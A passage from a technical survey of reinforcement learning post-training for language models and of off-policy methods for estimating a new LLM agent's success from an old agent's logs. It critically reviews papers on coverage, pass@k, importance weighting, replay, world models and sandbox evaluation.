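*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, from August 2026, tests this with the film-quotation task described earlier, which rewards only the exact wording. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model to make the quotation more likely and another to make it less likely, and left a third unmodified. They measured the probability of the quotation with 10,000 samples before and after reinforcement learning.

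| Model | Fine-tuned toward it: before | After | Unmodified: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% | 99.6% | 3.5% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% | 98.7% | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% | 92.5% | 0.31% | 0.71% |

The copies fine-tuned against the quotation never produced it before reinforcement learning, and none produced it afterward. Every copy that started out producing it at least 3.5% of the time ended above 90%. Size didn't make up for missing coverage, since the largest unmodified model never produced the quotation and learned nothing.

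The cases in between are harder to interpret. The unmodified Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps, then improved quickly. Qwen3-1.7B started with about a seventh of Qwen2-7B's probability, so by the 1/*p* rule its plateau would last nearly 300 steps. The paper counts Qwen3-1.7B as a failure, but its success rate had risen twentyfold by the end of the run, and a longer run might have succeeded.

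In the AIME test described earlier, which used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the fine-tuned copy that reached about 85% had started at 26.6%, and the unmodified model that stalled near 10% had started at 3.9%. That 3.9% was not enough for the mathematics problem in the training the model received, although 3.5% was enough for the quotation. There is no general threshold that a starting probability has to exceed.

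#### Partial credit

With partial credit, the unmodified model reached 92.2% on the same problem. Another language model checked each attempt for five key steps of the known solution, and later steps received much more credit than earlier ones. For the quotation, a reward based on the number of edits needed to correct the output brought Qwen3-1.7B to nearly 50%.

Partial credit helps because intermediate steps are much more common than complete solutions. Suppose a solution has five steps, and the model gets each one right 30% of the time once the previous ones are right. It then solves the whole problem in 0.24% of attempts, or about once in 410. But it gets the first step right in 30% of attempts, so training can make that step reliable, then the next one. The attempts needed to find each step then add up to about 17, instead of multiplying to 410.

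The paper's evidence does not fully support its conclusion that dense rewards can teach behaviors with vanishing support in the base model. The models that benefited already solved the AIME problem about once in 26 attempts and produced the quotation about once in 200. The copy fine-tuned against the AIME answer never solved the problem in 128 samples. With partial credit, its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it still never gave the right answer. The judge also needed the solution in advance.

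### How coverage can collapse during training

A model can also start with excellent coverage and lose it. Huang and colleagues prove this for a single prompt with three kinds of response. The best response has reward 1 and probability 1/6, and a runner-up has reward 1 − 3ε and probability 1/3. The remaining probability of 1/2 is spread evenly over about 1/ε responses with reward 0. Response coverage is 6, so Best-of-N finds the best response after six draws on average.

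The model has one adjustable score per response and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. REINFORCE uses exact gradients, so there is no sampling noise, and each update changes the score of response *i* in proportion to

$$\pi(i)\,\big(r(i)-J\big)$$

where *J* is the current average reward. For ε = 0.01, *J* starts at 0.49. The best response's score then rises in proportion to 1/6 × 0.51, or 0.085, and the runner-up's in proportion to 1/3 × 0.48, or 0.16. The runner-up gains almost twice as fast despite its lower reward, because the model writes it twice as often.

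The hundred worthless responses make this worse. Each has a probability of only 0.5%, so their individual scores barely fall. Training reduces their total probability mainly by raising the runner-up's score, which in a softmax takes probability from every other response, including the best one. The average reward keeps rising toward 0.97, but the best response soon becomes rarer. Without a KL penalty, its probability drops to about one in ten trillion before it recovers. The gradient for its score is proportional to that probability, so the recovery takes trillions of steps. Judged by the reward curve, training would appear to go well and then level off slightly below the maximum.

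The theorem covers every ε up to 1/64 and every learning rate α up to 1/5, with or without a KL penalty toward the base model. Before the policy can settle within ε of the best reward, its response coverage must pass through a value of more than

$$\tfrac{1}{7}\,e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}$$

and the number of steps is at least

$$\frac{e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}}{630\,\alpha\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$$

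For ε = 0.0001, response coverage worsens to more than 10 billion. For ε = 0.01, the general bound is about 1.7, which is uninformative because coverage starts at 6. Without the penalty, the exponent in the bound on the number of steps becomes 1/(16ε), which is much larger for small ε.

A strong penalty for moving away from the base model can keep the best response at a reasonable probability, but it also preserves the worthless responses. For the policy to end within ε of the best reward, the penalty's weight can be at most about 2.2ε. A penalty that weak has little effect until the best response has already become exponentially rare.

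The construction needs two responses with nearly equal rewards, so it applies most naturally to graded scores, such as the share of tests a program passes. With a pass-or-fail reward and only one prompt, the average reward is the success probability, so coverage improves whenever the average reward does. With several prompts, the average can rise while the success probability on one of them falls, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

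### Resetting the reference policy

Huang and colleagues show that a change to the KL penalty prevents the collapse. Training proceeds in rounds, and each round begins by making the current model the new reference. The penalty toward this reference is strong, so the model moves only a little per round, but it can go far over many rounds. If each round finds the exact optimum, the new policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta\, r(x,y)}$$

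where a smaller η means a stronger penalty. The factor by which a response gains depends only on its reward and not on how often the model writes it. The best response therefore gains on the runner-up in every round. With η = 1 and ε = 0.01, it goes from half as likely as the runner-up to twice as likely in 47 rounds, which brings the policy within ε of the best reward. In general, the shortfall after *t* exact rounds is at most log *C*/(η*t*), where *C* is the base model's response coverage, and coverage never gets worse along the way.

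Real training finds each optimum only approximately. The main theorem allows for this if the KL divergence between each round's result and its exact optimum is at most

$$\frac{1}{64\,C\,T^2\log(eT)}$$

over *T* rounds. The final shortfall is then at most log(2*C*)/(η*T*). For the example above, this guarantee takes 249 rounds and a tolerance of about 6 × 10^−9 nats, which is far stricter than anything a practitioner would check. The theorem also guarantees that, on most prompts, an optimal response never becomes less than half as likely as under the base model. After 100 rounds, "most" means at least 79% of prompts, and the exceptions could be the hard ones.

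To show that complete algorithms can meet the tolerance, Huang and colleagues assume that the policy is a softmax over fixed features and that the reward is linear in the same features. A version of PPO, another common algorithm, then needs a number of gradient steps proportional to *C*/ε³, up to logarithms and a constant for the size of the features and weights. The number of samples is also proportional to the number of features. A real network's features change as it learns. Huang and colleagues leave multi-turn agents to future work.

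In a simulation of a similar problem, the best response starts with probability 1/16 and the runner-up has a reward of 0.8. With a fixed reference, the policy first reached an average reward of 0.99 after 7,364 steps. Resetting the reference every 100 steps reduced this to 2,911 steps, and resetting it every 10 steps reduced it to 520. Developers already use some form of reset, for instance in training DeepSeek-R1 and the Kimi models. Other recipes have no KL penalty and only clip the probability ratios in the objective. It is an open question whether clipping alone preserves coverage.

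Resets can't add coverage that was missing from the start. The exact update multiplies existing probabilities, so a response with zero probability stays at zero. The bound on the number of steps is also proportional to the base model's coverage coefficient.

### The dispute over new capabilities

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) started the current debate by comparing models before and after training by pass@k. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, the trained models did better at small *k*, but the base models caught up as *k* grew. This suggests that training mostly increases the frequency of solutions the base model could already produce.

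The three prompts with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001 show how this pattern can arise. Suppose training raises the first to 0.99 and the second to 0.6, but lowers the third to 0.0001. The average success rate for one attempt rises from 20% to 53%, but pass@1,000 falls from 88% to 70%, and response coverage worsens from 337 to more than 3,300. The trained model is better for a user who takes one answer, but worse as a starting point for a long search.

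At large *k*, lucky guesses can also raise pass@k. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts. A base model that catches up at that point hasn't necessarily found a valid derivation.

Zhu and colleagues summarize the main replies. *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that much longer training does extend the set of solvable problems. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) attribute apparent gains to the model recombining skills it already had. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes them to training amplifying behavior latent in the base model.

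These positions are closer than they seem. If training on shorter problems raises the reliability of each step in the five-step problem from 30% to 90%, the success rate on the complete problem rises from 0.24% to 59%. A problem that used to take 410 attempts on average now takes fewer than two. The model has learned no new kind of step, so one can call this recombination or a new capability. Huang and colleagues cite theoretical work by Bu and colleagues (2026) in which a staged curriculum reduces the required number of samples from exponential to polynomial.

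Higher accuracy on a single attempt is weak evidence in this dispute, because accuracy can improve even when the reward is random. In another experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Training on 100 mathematics prompts improved its accuracy on mathematics tests. With 10,000 prompts on many subjects, its accuracy barely improved on one test and fell on another. OLMo 3, which lacks Qwen's strong bias toward correct mathematics, dropped from 86% to about 32% on GSM8K after training with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts. The researchers' explanation is that random rewards on a narrow set of prompts reinforce whatever the model already tends to write, which helps only if that is usually right.

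### Does training extend what an agent can solve?

An agent can use the result of one tool call to choose the next, so the number of tool calls allowed per run matters as well as the number of runs. Zhai and colleagues proposed pass@(k,T), the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds when each may use up to *T* tool calls. They used it to test whether the findings of Yue and colleagues hold for agents.

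They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for 1,000 steps on 200 questions, rewarding only exact answers. They fine-tuned another copy on expert runs for the same 200 questions. The test had 100 questions of each of three kinds, with 64 runs per question and up to five searches per run. They used mathematics problems, without the search tool, as a control because neither copy had trained on them.

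| Questions | Base model solves | Trained with rewards | Newly solved | No longer solved | Fine-tuned on expert runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 | 89 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 | 85 |
| Two searches in sequence | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 | 73 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends the set of questions an agent can solve when it must search in sequence. Too few questions switched to establish this. By an exact sign test, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time if each question were equally likely to switch in either direction. Six questions also switched in the mathematics control. Combining both kinds of search question gives ten gains and two losses, for which the probability is about 4%, but that grouping was chosen after seeing the results.

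There are other reasons to be cautious about the four-point gain in pass@64. On a single attempt at the sequential questions, the trained agent scored 33.5% and the base model 36.3%. The trained agent's 64 runs also contained more distinct sequences of searches per question, 45.5 on average compared with 40.1, and more varied attempts can raise pass@64 without any new skill. Changing the sampling temperature could have a similar effect, but Zhai and colleagues didn't test this. The trained agent's pass@64 also went from 78% to 81% in the last 150 training steps, a change almost as large as the total gain.

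The base model may also have been able to solve some of the newly solved questions, since 64 failures are compatible with a success probability of up to 4.6%. If training raised the probability on a question from 1% to 5%, the chance of at least one success in 64 runs would rise from 47% to 96%, and the question could easily appear to be newly solvable. Running the base model another 1,000 times on each of the five questions would help settle this.

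Zhai and colleagues examined the runs on these five questions and found that the base model usually retrieved the right first document but failed to use it to choose the right second search. They describe training as reweighting strategies that the base model already had. This fits the coverage theory well, but it is a weaker claim than saying that training solved questions the base model could never solve.

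There is better evidence that the two kinds of training differ. On the sequential questions, the agent trained with rewards solved nine that the fine-tuned agent didn't, and the fine-tuned agent solved one that the other didn't. If the two agents were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The fine-tuned agent used only 14.7 different search sequences per question, so imitating one expert run per question probably narrowed its coverage.

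### Where the gains of trained agents come from

Zhu and colleagues used the same metric in November 2026 for agents based on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The tasks were programming with feedback from tests, database queries, function calls and a small navigation game. The trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts increased to 128. This evidence is broader than Zhai and colleagues', but a base model could still catch up after thousands of attempts.

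The advantage depended on the number of turns. With eight attempts, training raised the 4B agent's success on programming tasks from 48.3% to 59.0% when it had the full ten turns, but lowered it from 34.0% to 29.2% when it had a quarter of them. When Zhu and colleagues varied the turn limit at random during training, success was 61.2% with all ten turns and 38.1% with a quarter of them. The loss under tight limits therefore came from always training with the full number of turns.

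To find out what had improved, the researchers gave both 4B agents the same histories and compared their next actions. The trained agent chose the better action in only 46.8% of cases in programming and 42.8% in the game. After an error the researchers had inserted, however, it did better in 67.3% of cases in programming and 65.7% in the game. When both agents continued programming from the same error, the trained agent succeeded 38.5% of the time and the base model 22.9%.

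An agent that recovers from more of its errors can be much more likely to complete a long run. In the earlier example, a 5% chance of a fatal error at each of 50 turns gave 1/*p* = 13. If the agent learns to recover from half of those errors, 1/*p* falls to 3.5, even if it makes as many mistakes as before.

### Likelihood ratios of complete runs

Zhu and colleagues also measured how likely the trained agent's runs are under the base model. On Terminal-Bench, single actions remained plausible. The trained agent's actions had an average negative log probability of 12.2 nats under the base model, compared with 10.3 for the base model's own actions, so a typical action was about seven times less likely.

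Over a complete run, the logarithms of such ratios add up. With the trained agent as target policy and the base model as behavior policy, the log of the trajectory ratio reached about 228 for the trained agent's successful runs, which is a ratio of about 10^99. For the base model's own successful runs, the log was about 26. Spread evenly over 50 turns, the limit in this test, 228 nats would be 4.6 nats per turn, or a factor of about 96. The measurement confirms that trajectory ratios can become extremely large for real agents, even when each action looks reasonable.

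Longer runs accumulate larger ratios, so Zhu and colleagues also compared runs of similar length on the same task. The gap between the trained agent's runs and the base model's was still 186 nats on Terminal-Bench and 806 nats on BFCL, the function-calling benchmark.

The absolute values are probably somewhat distorted. If runs are sampled from the distribution in the denominator, the trajectory ratio averages at most 1 across all runs, so the average log ratio of the successful runs can't exceed the log of one over the success rate. For an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, that limit is about 3. The value of 26 for the base model's own successes is too high for any realistic success rate. A likely reason is that the agents sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p cutoff of 0.9, both of which favor probable tokens, while the ratios used the models' unmodified probabilities. The same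 mismatch may have inflated the value of 228.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the low probability of complete runs could explain why base models don't match trained agents even with many attempts. But any particular long run is improbable, even under the model that generated it, as in the earlier 5,000-token example.

Much of the ratio may also come from wording. In the earlier example of interchangeable comments, a fixed choice of wording added about 69 nats over 50 turns without changing any command. Reinforcement learning can easily produce such habits because it reinforces everything in a successful run, including phrases that didn't contribute to the success.

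The agents differ far less in success rate than in the probability of an exact text. On BFCL, a gap of 806 nats corresponds to a factor of about 10^350 in that probability. Yet with the full number of turns, GRPO raised the share of tasks solved within eight attempts only from 26.4% to 30.2% for the 4B agent and from 37.8% to 45.0% for the 8B agent. An enormous number of different texts can complete a task, and the base model's chance of success is the sum of its probabilities for all of them.

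## Can logs from one agent show how another would do?

Developers who are considering replacing an agent often have thousands of logged runs of the old one with known outcomes. Off-policy evaluation uses these runs to estimate how well the new agent would do, without the expense of running it or the risk of its mistakes affecting real accounts and databases. The average logged outcome describes only the old agent, so the estimate must correct for everything the new agent does differently.

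### Reweighting the old agent's runs

Importance weighting multiplies the outcome *R* of each logged run by the run's trajectory ratio *w*, with the new agent as the target policy:

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(\tau_i)\,R(\tau_i)$$

If the new agent would produce a run three times as often as the old one, that run gets a weight of three. The estimate is right on average if both agents face the same environment and the old agent could have produced every run that the new one could. A common variant, the self-normalized estimate, divides by the sum of the weights instead of *n*. It has a small bias but always stays within the range of the logged outcomes.

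If rewards arrive during the run, a per-step version weights each reward only by the action ratios up to that point, because later actions can't change that reward. When the new agent makes every logged action 1.2 times as likely, a reward at turn 5 gets a weight of 2.5, compared with 9,100 for a reward at turn 50. The per-step version doesn't help when the only reward is a pass or fail at the end.

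Doubly robust estimators combine the weights with a model that predicts outcomes. For single responses, Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, give the form

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat g(\tilde y_j)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big(g(y_i)-\hat g(y_i)\big)$$

The first sum averages the predicted scores of the new model's responses. The second uses logged responses with known scores *g* to correct the prediction errors. With enough data, the result is accurate if either the predictions or the weights are right. Suppose the prediction model gives every response 0.5 and the new model's true average is 0.8. The correction then has to add 0.3, but it adds almost nothing if nearly all the weights in the log are close to zero. Xiang and colleagues prove that the estimate in this case keeps most of the prediction model's error.

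#### Weights that collapse onto one run

The effective sample size measures how evenly the weights are spread:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

It equals the number of runs if all weights are the same and falls to 1 if one run has all the weight.

Suppose an agent chooses between commands A and B at each of 50 turns. The old agent picks each half the time, and the new one picks A 80% of the time. Each A multiplies a run's weight by 1.6 and each B by 0.4, so a run with one more A and one fewer B has four times the weight. If a log has eight runs with 31, 28, 27, 26, 25, 23, 22 and 20 As, the run with 31 As has 98% of the total weight, and the effective sample size is 1.04. The self-normalized estimate is therefore close to 1 if that run succeeded and close to 0 if it failed.

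The unnormalized estimate would be below 1% even if all eight runs had succeeded, because the largest weight is 0.06. Weights average 1 in the long run, but most of that average comes from runs with around 40 As, and only about one in 84,000 of the old agent's runs has at least 40. The variance of the weights grows exponentially with the number of turns, so in a very large log, about 4.8 million more runs would be needed to add one to the effective sample size.

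In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) saw the same collapse on four agent benchmarks. The trajectory ratios spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, even though these estimators had the old agent's exact token probabilities. On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the self-normalized estimate relied on a single run, and its ranking of the agents did not correlate with the true ranking.

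### When the effective sample size looks healthy

A high effective sample size can be misleading, even though a low one is a clear warning. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) used Llama 3.3 70B's responses to 4,961 user prompts to evaluate four other policies. GPT-5 supplied the reference scores, and a cheaper model judged every response. The raw weights were nearly useless, so Landesberg and Narayan smoothed them by making them depend only on the cheaper model's score.

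| Target policy | Effective sample size, raw | After smoothing | Logged responses typical of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model and prompt, new random seed | 26% | 99% | 80% |
| Same model, different system prompt | 0.6% | 95% | 49% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82% | 19% |
| Deliberately unhelpful model | 0.4% | 85% | 26% |

After smoothing, the effective sample size looked excellent, but the estimates ranked only 47% of policy pairs correctly, slightly worse than chance. The ranking was correct for 94% of pairs when the cheap judge, calibrated against some of the reference scores, scored fresh responses from each policy. A doubly robust estimate that also used the logged responses did no better.

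The effective sample size depends only on the weights. Setting every weight to 1 makes it equal to the number of logged runs, but the estimate is then the old policy's average, whichever policy we evaluate. In the example with commands A and B, equal weights would give an effective sample size of 8, although the new agent averages 40 As and no logged run has more than 31.

Landesberg and Narayan therefore also ask how often the log reaches the responses that the target typically writes. If a share α of the target's responses and a share β of the logged ones fall in some region, the standard error is at least

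$$\frac{\sigma\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$$

where σ is the noise in the scores and χ² measures how differently the two policies behave within the region. If 90% of the target's responses fall in a region that contains only 1% of the log, the same precision takes 90 times as much data as it would if the region contained 90% of the log. The limit applies to correct weights. Smoothed weights can give a smaller standard error, but only by introducing bias.

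The last column of the table estimates β as the share of logged responses that fall in a region containing 90% of the target's own responses. A logged response falls in this region if it is no more surprising per token, under the target's probabilities, than those responses. Landesberg and Narayan advise against relying on logs when the share is below 70%, a threshold they set for about 5,000 prompts. But low shares explain only part of the failure. They raise the limit by a factor of at most 2.1, while the limit rose by a factor of 24 to 61 in total for the three policies that differ from the logged one. Most of the increase must therefore come from differences within the region. The probabilities were also unreliable, since the policy with the same model and prompt had a raw effective sample size of 26% when it should have been near 100%. The experiment can't separate the effect of unreliable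 probabilities from that of poor coverage, and it tested only single responses.

### Missing, thin and singular overlap

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues distinguish three levels of what they call weak support, and different things can still be estimated at each.

When there is no overlap, the new agent sometimes does things that the log can't contain. Suppose the old agent had to pass every refund above $500 to a person, and the new agent may decide these cases itself. As with the earlier database permission, a longer log wouldn't help, but one can still evaluate the new agent's other runs. If those are 80 of every 100 runs, and 60 of them succeed, the overall success rate is between 60% and 80%, because the remaining 20 could all fail or all succeed.

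With thin overlap, the old agent could produce every run of the new one, but it produces some of them so rarely that the weights have an enormous variance, as with the agents that choose between A and B. Under the survey's formal definition, overlap is thin only if the ratio has no upper limit. For language models with a finite vocabulary and a maximum length, the ratio always has a limit. In the example it is 1.6^50, or about 16 billion, so the overlap would count as strong even though no realistic log is large enough. The success rate can still be estimated in principle, and capping the largest weights reduces the noise but adds some bias.

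At the third level, the trajectories are singular, which in the simplest case means that no run can occur under both agents. Suppose every tool result includes the software's version number, and an update has changed it. No new run can then match an old one word for word, even if both agents issue the same commands with the same effects. The ratio of complete runs doesn't exist, and the log is useless until somebody changes the description of a run. Deleting the version number is enough if the number affects neither the agents nor the software. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues also place a user's unobserved intentions at this level, but the problem there is missing information, which can occur even when the runs overlap completely.

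They warn against mistaking missing overlap for thin overlap. Capped weights give a stable number in both cases, but with missing overlap, no amount of data makes that number correct. It may not be possible to tell from the log which case applies. If 20% of the new agent's runs are impossible for the old one, the weights average 0.8 in the long run. But thin overlap can also give a low average in any log of realistic size, and in the log of eight runs the average was below 0.01.

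### Replaying a log after switching models

Some developers use logs without any weights. A router is a program that picks a model for each request or, in some cases, for each step of an agent's run. Developers can test a router cheaply by replaying logged runs and looking up what each model did. This assumes that the rest of the run would have stayed the same. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) tested this assumption by switching models in the middle of real runs.

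The agents repaired software from SWE-bench Verified with command-line tools, with at most 50 steps. One used Qwen3-4B and the other the larger Qwen3-14B, both compressed and run at temperature 0. Gonuguntla forked each run at 30% and 70% of its length. For each fork, Gonuguntla replayed the recorded commands up to that point in a fresh container, and then either the same model or the other one continued with the same message history. The runs continued by the same model show how much changes without a switch. The rebuilt environments were faithful, since 99.99% of the 11,702 replayed commands gave the same return code as before.

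After an early switch, the next action differed from the logged one in 74% of runs when the larger model took over and in 77% when the smaller one did. When the same model continued, the next action differed in 35% of runs for the smaller model and 6% for the larger one. The next table shows the share of the logged run's remaining states that the live run reached before its first different action.

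| Switch | Fork | Valid states after the switch | Valid states with the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large | Early | 3% | 27% |
| Small to large | Late | 34% | 63% |
| Large to small | Early | 8% | 74% |
| Large to small | Late | 39% | 86% |

Replaying an early switch therefore evaluates more than 90% of later decisions in situations that never arose. The measure compares exact command strings, so two commands with the same effect but different formatting count as a divergence. Comparing repeated runs of the same model partly allows for this. The small model wasn't deterministic even at temperature 0, since almost all of its repeated runs eventually diverged.

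Gonuguntla then tested whether the evaluator could predict if a run would succeed after a switch. The evaluator looked up whether the model that took over had solved the same task in its own complete logged run. Its predictions were right in 97% to 100% of cases, but only because almost every run failed. It missed all three successes that occurred, and neither of the two it predicted happened. Always predicting failure would have been more accurate, since it would have been wrong only about the three successes.

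Five cases are very few, and they aren't independent. Two of the missed successes were on the same task, and both false predictions probably came from a single logged success of the larger model. The agents solved only 0–3% of tasks, so the experiment can't show how often replay would choose the wrong router for capable agents. The evidence that the replayed states are wrong is much stronger, because it comes from 717 forked runs.

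The evaluator also did not try to correct for the switch. Gonuguntla expects importance weights to fail over 50 steps and leaves the test to later work. These logs would have been a poor basis for weighting anyway, because at temperature 0 the old agent is meant to take only one action in each situation, and the probabilities of the accidental variation between runs are unknown.

### Evaluating one turn at a time

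One way to keep the weights manageable is to evaluate only a few coarse choices per turn. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, evaluated a deployed health coach that can search the web, run code and send email. They reduced each turn to two choices: which tool to use, if any, and whether to answer briefly or in detail. The log covers the eight resulting actions far better than it could cover complete texts. They estimated the old agent's probabilities with classifiers and capped the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them.

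Always using a tool had the highest combined score, 0.30, compared with 0.04 for never using one. The 95% intervals ran from 0.00 to 0.52 and from −0.05 to 0.20, so the data don't establish which policy is better. Always using a tool also did slightly worse on both components that the paper reports separately, one for tool results and engagement and the other for user satisfaction. Its lead therefore depends on how the combined score weights these components for different users. It did worse on both among users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, but the study had only seven users and 280 rated turns.

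The main limitation is that the estimate describes changing the choice at one turn while the old agent handles the rest of the conversation. Ozolcer and Bae make no claim about long-term value. If a tool call confuses the user three turns later, the per-turn score doesn't reflect that confusion. The method also assumes that the same model keeps writing the text, so it can't be used to evaluate a new model.

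Capping causes much larger errors for complete runs. With a cap of 50, a run with a ratio of 9,100 gets only 1/182 of its correct weight. If most of the new agent's successes are runs like this, the estimate will be far too low.

### Simulating the environment

A world model predicts how the environment responds to an action, so a new agent can act inside it and be evaluated without importance weights. Liu, Xiong and colleagues trained world models on logs from old agents and used them to rank new agents. In six comparisons, the rank correlation with real results ranged from 0.67 to 0.90 and averaged 0.82, compared with 0.48 for self-normalized importance weighting.

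The task was easier than it sounds because five of the six comparisons ranked only five versions of one agent, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions replaced by random ones. More random actions usually make an agent worse, so a simulator can get this order right without being able to tell two competent agents apart. Correlations based on five versions are also very uncertain, and in one comparison the 95% interval ran from −0.91 to 1. The sixth comparison, which included two differently trained agents, had a correlation of 0.81. Rank correlations don't show whether the predicted success rates are right.

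The method's formula is also flawed. It favors tool results after which the new agent would probably do what the old agent did in the log, whereas a real environment's response depends only on what has already happened. Suppose a server returns error A or B with equal probability, and the agent has one action left. After A, both agents always apply the same fix, and after B, each picks one of ten fixes at random. At full strength, the formula makes A appear 91% of the time. Liu, Xiong and colleagues state that at this strength it reproduces the new agent's runs exactly, but this isn't true in general, because the formula omits the division by the old agent's probabilities. The steering did help with ranking. On WebShop, a simulated online store, removing it lowered the correlation from 0.90 to 0.30.

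Other simulators use a general language model to write the tool results. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the complete state of an environment, a tool call and the tool's code, and asked for the resulting state. When the call changed nothing, the models were right at least 97% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 got the new state right in 22% of cases when the call changed one or two values, and in 4% when it changed seven to twelve. The models answered without extended reasoning, and scoring required an exact match even though some values, such as clock times, may have been impossible to infer. Still, evaluating an agent depends on getting these changes right. If an agent deletes a file and the simulator doesn't record the deletion, a later attempt to read the file will wrongly succeed.

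*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a simulator that keeps an explicit record of the current state and uses a reference book of rules and examples compiled from old logs. In two text games, the actions an agent chose in this simulator were valid in the real game more often than those chosen in a simulator that used only prompting. This shows that the simulator tracks consequences better, which is a weaker result than predicting the agent's success rate. *C-World* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.883 between its simulated tools and real execution.

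These simulators all still need coverage. If the old agent never issued a refund, the log doesn't show how the payment system handles one, and the simulator has to predict the result from general knowledge. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, describes simulated responses that diverge from any real environment as an agent explores states missing from the simulator's training data. With importance weighting, uneven weights are at least some sign of poor coverage. A simulator may show no such sign, so its users need to check it against real runs.

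### Matching similar responses

Xiang and colleagues propose OTROPE, a method that replaces likelihood ratios with similarity. It represents human-graded old responses and ungraded new ones as points in an embedding space, where similar texts lie close together. Optimal transport then finds weights for the old responses that make them resemble the new ones as closely as possible. These weights replace *w*/*n* in the doubly robust formula. They always add up to one, so the correction can't vanish as it does with tiny likelihood ratios.

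The researchers tested this by estimating how often people prefer a model's answers to its competitors' answers. With a weighted combination of small language models as judges, the average error for GPT-4 was 4.9 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for the ordinary doubly robust estimate. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the errors were 1.0 and 6.5 points, respectively. With a simple word-count representation instead of a neural embedding, the advantage was less consistent, and the ordinary estimate was better in one of four tests.

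The guarantee requires that the old responses cover the new ones in the embedding space and that the judges make similar errors on similar texts. The earlier cleanup command could easily violate the second condition, because it is harmless on a test database but destructive in production. Precision also improves slowly if the responses vary in many ways. With ten effective dimensions, it takes about 1,000 times as many graded responses to halve the part of the error bound that depends on their number.

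Xiang and colleagues leave multi-turn interactions to future work. Their method would save less effort with agents than with single responses, because someone would first have to run the new agent in an environment, and the method would reduce only the effort of grading.

### Bounds instead of a single estimate

When overlap is missing, an evaluator can report the range of values consistent with the log. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) splits the target policy's value into two parts. It uses importance weights to estimate the part that the log covers and computes bounds for the rest. In the refund example, the range without further assumptions was 60% to 80%. If the old agent's success rate is 55%, this range is enough to prefer the new agent, but if it is 70%, the range doesn't show which agent is better.

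A smoothness assumption can narrow the range. Suppose the most similar covered cases succeed 70% of the time, and the success rate of the uncovered cases is assumed to differ from that by at most 20 percentage points. The uncovered fifth then succeeds between 50% and 90% of the time, so the overall success rate is between 70% and 78%. The log can't be used to confirm the assumed limit, because it contains no outcomes from the uncovered cases.

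The ranges from this approach reflect what the logs leave unknown, but they may be too wide to be useful for long runs. In the earlier example, 39% of runs had met a gap after 50 turns, so the range without further assumptions is 39 percentage points wide. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues list finding the best possible bounds for complete trajectories as an open problem, and note that multiplying bounds for single steps won't produce them. The calculation also assumes a precise estimate for the covered part, which thin overlap can prevent.

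### Running the new agent in a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated copy of the environment where the new agent can run without affecting the real one. The precision of the result then doesn't depend on the old agent. A hundred independent runs estimate a success rate with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, regardless of the trajectory ratio or the number of turns per run.

If the question is about one decision, developers can save most of the work by restoring a snapshot of the environment from just before that decision and trying a different action. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) proves that this gives the correct average effect even when part of the state is hidden. Suppose the same history precedes 100 snapshots, and in half of them a service is broken without the agent having noticed. Restoring all 100 keeps the broken and working services in the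 right proportion, so developers don't need to know which snapshots have the broken service. The proof requires faithful snapshots and an agent whose choice depends on the hidden state only through the history. It also covers only changes to a single action, after which a fixed policy finishes the run.

This approach works well for command-line tasks, as Gonuguntla's rebuilt containers show. Live websites and human users are harder, because nobody can return a customer to the state they were in before a message. A sandbox has to replace them with simulations, which can have the same faults as a world model.

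Fresh runs also need grading, and a judge that was accurate for the old model may not be for the new one. In Landesberg and Narayan's experiment, a judge calibrated on the old model's responses overrated a deliberately unhelpful model by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. They recommend checking the calibration with about 50 to 200 trusted labels for each new policy. Old logs can still save money by supplying realistic tasks and most of the labels for calibration. Liu, Xiong and colleagues also suggest using a world model to rank many candidate agents from logs, then using real runs to choose among the best or the most closely matched.

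## What guarantees remain when no useful bound on coverage is known?

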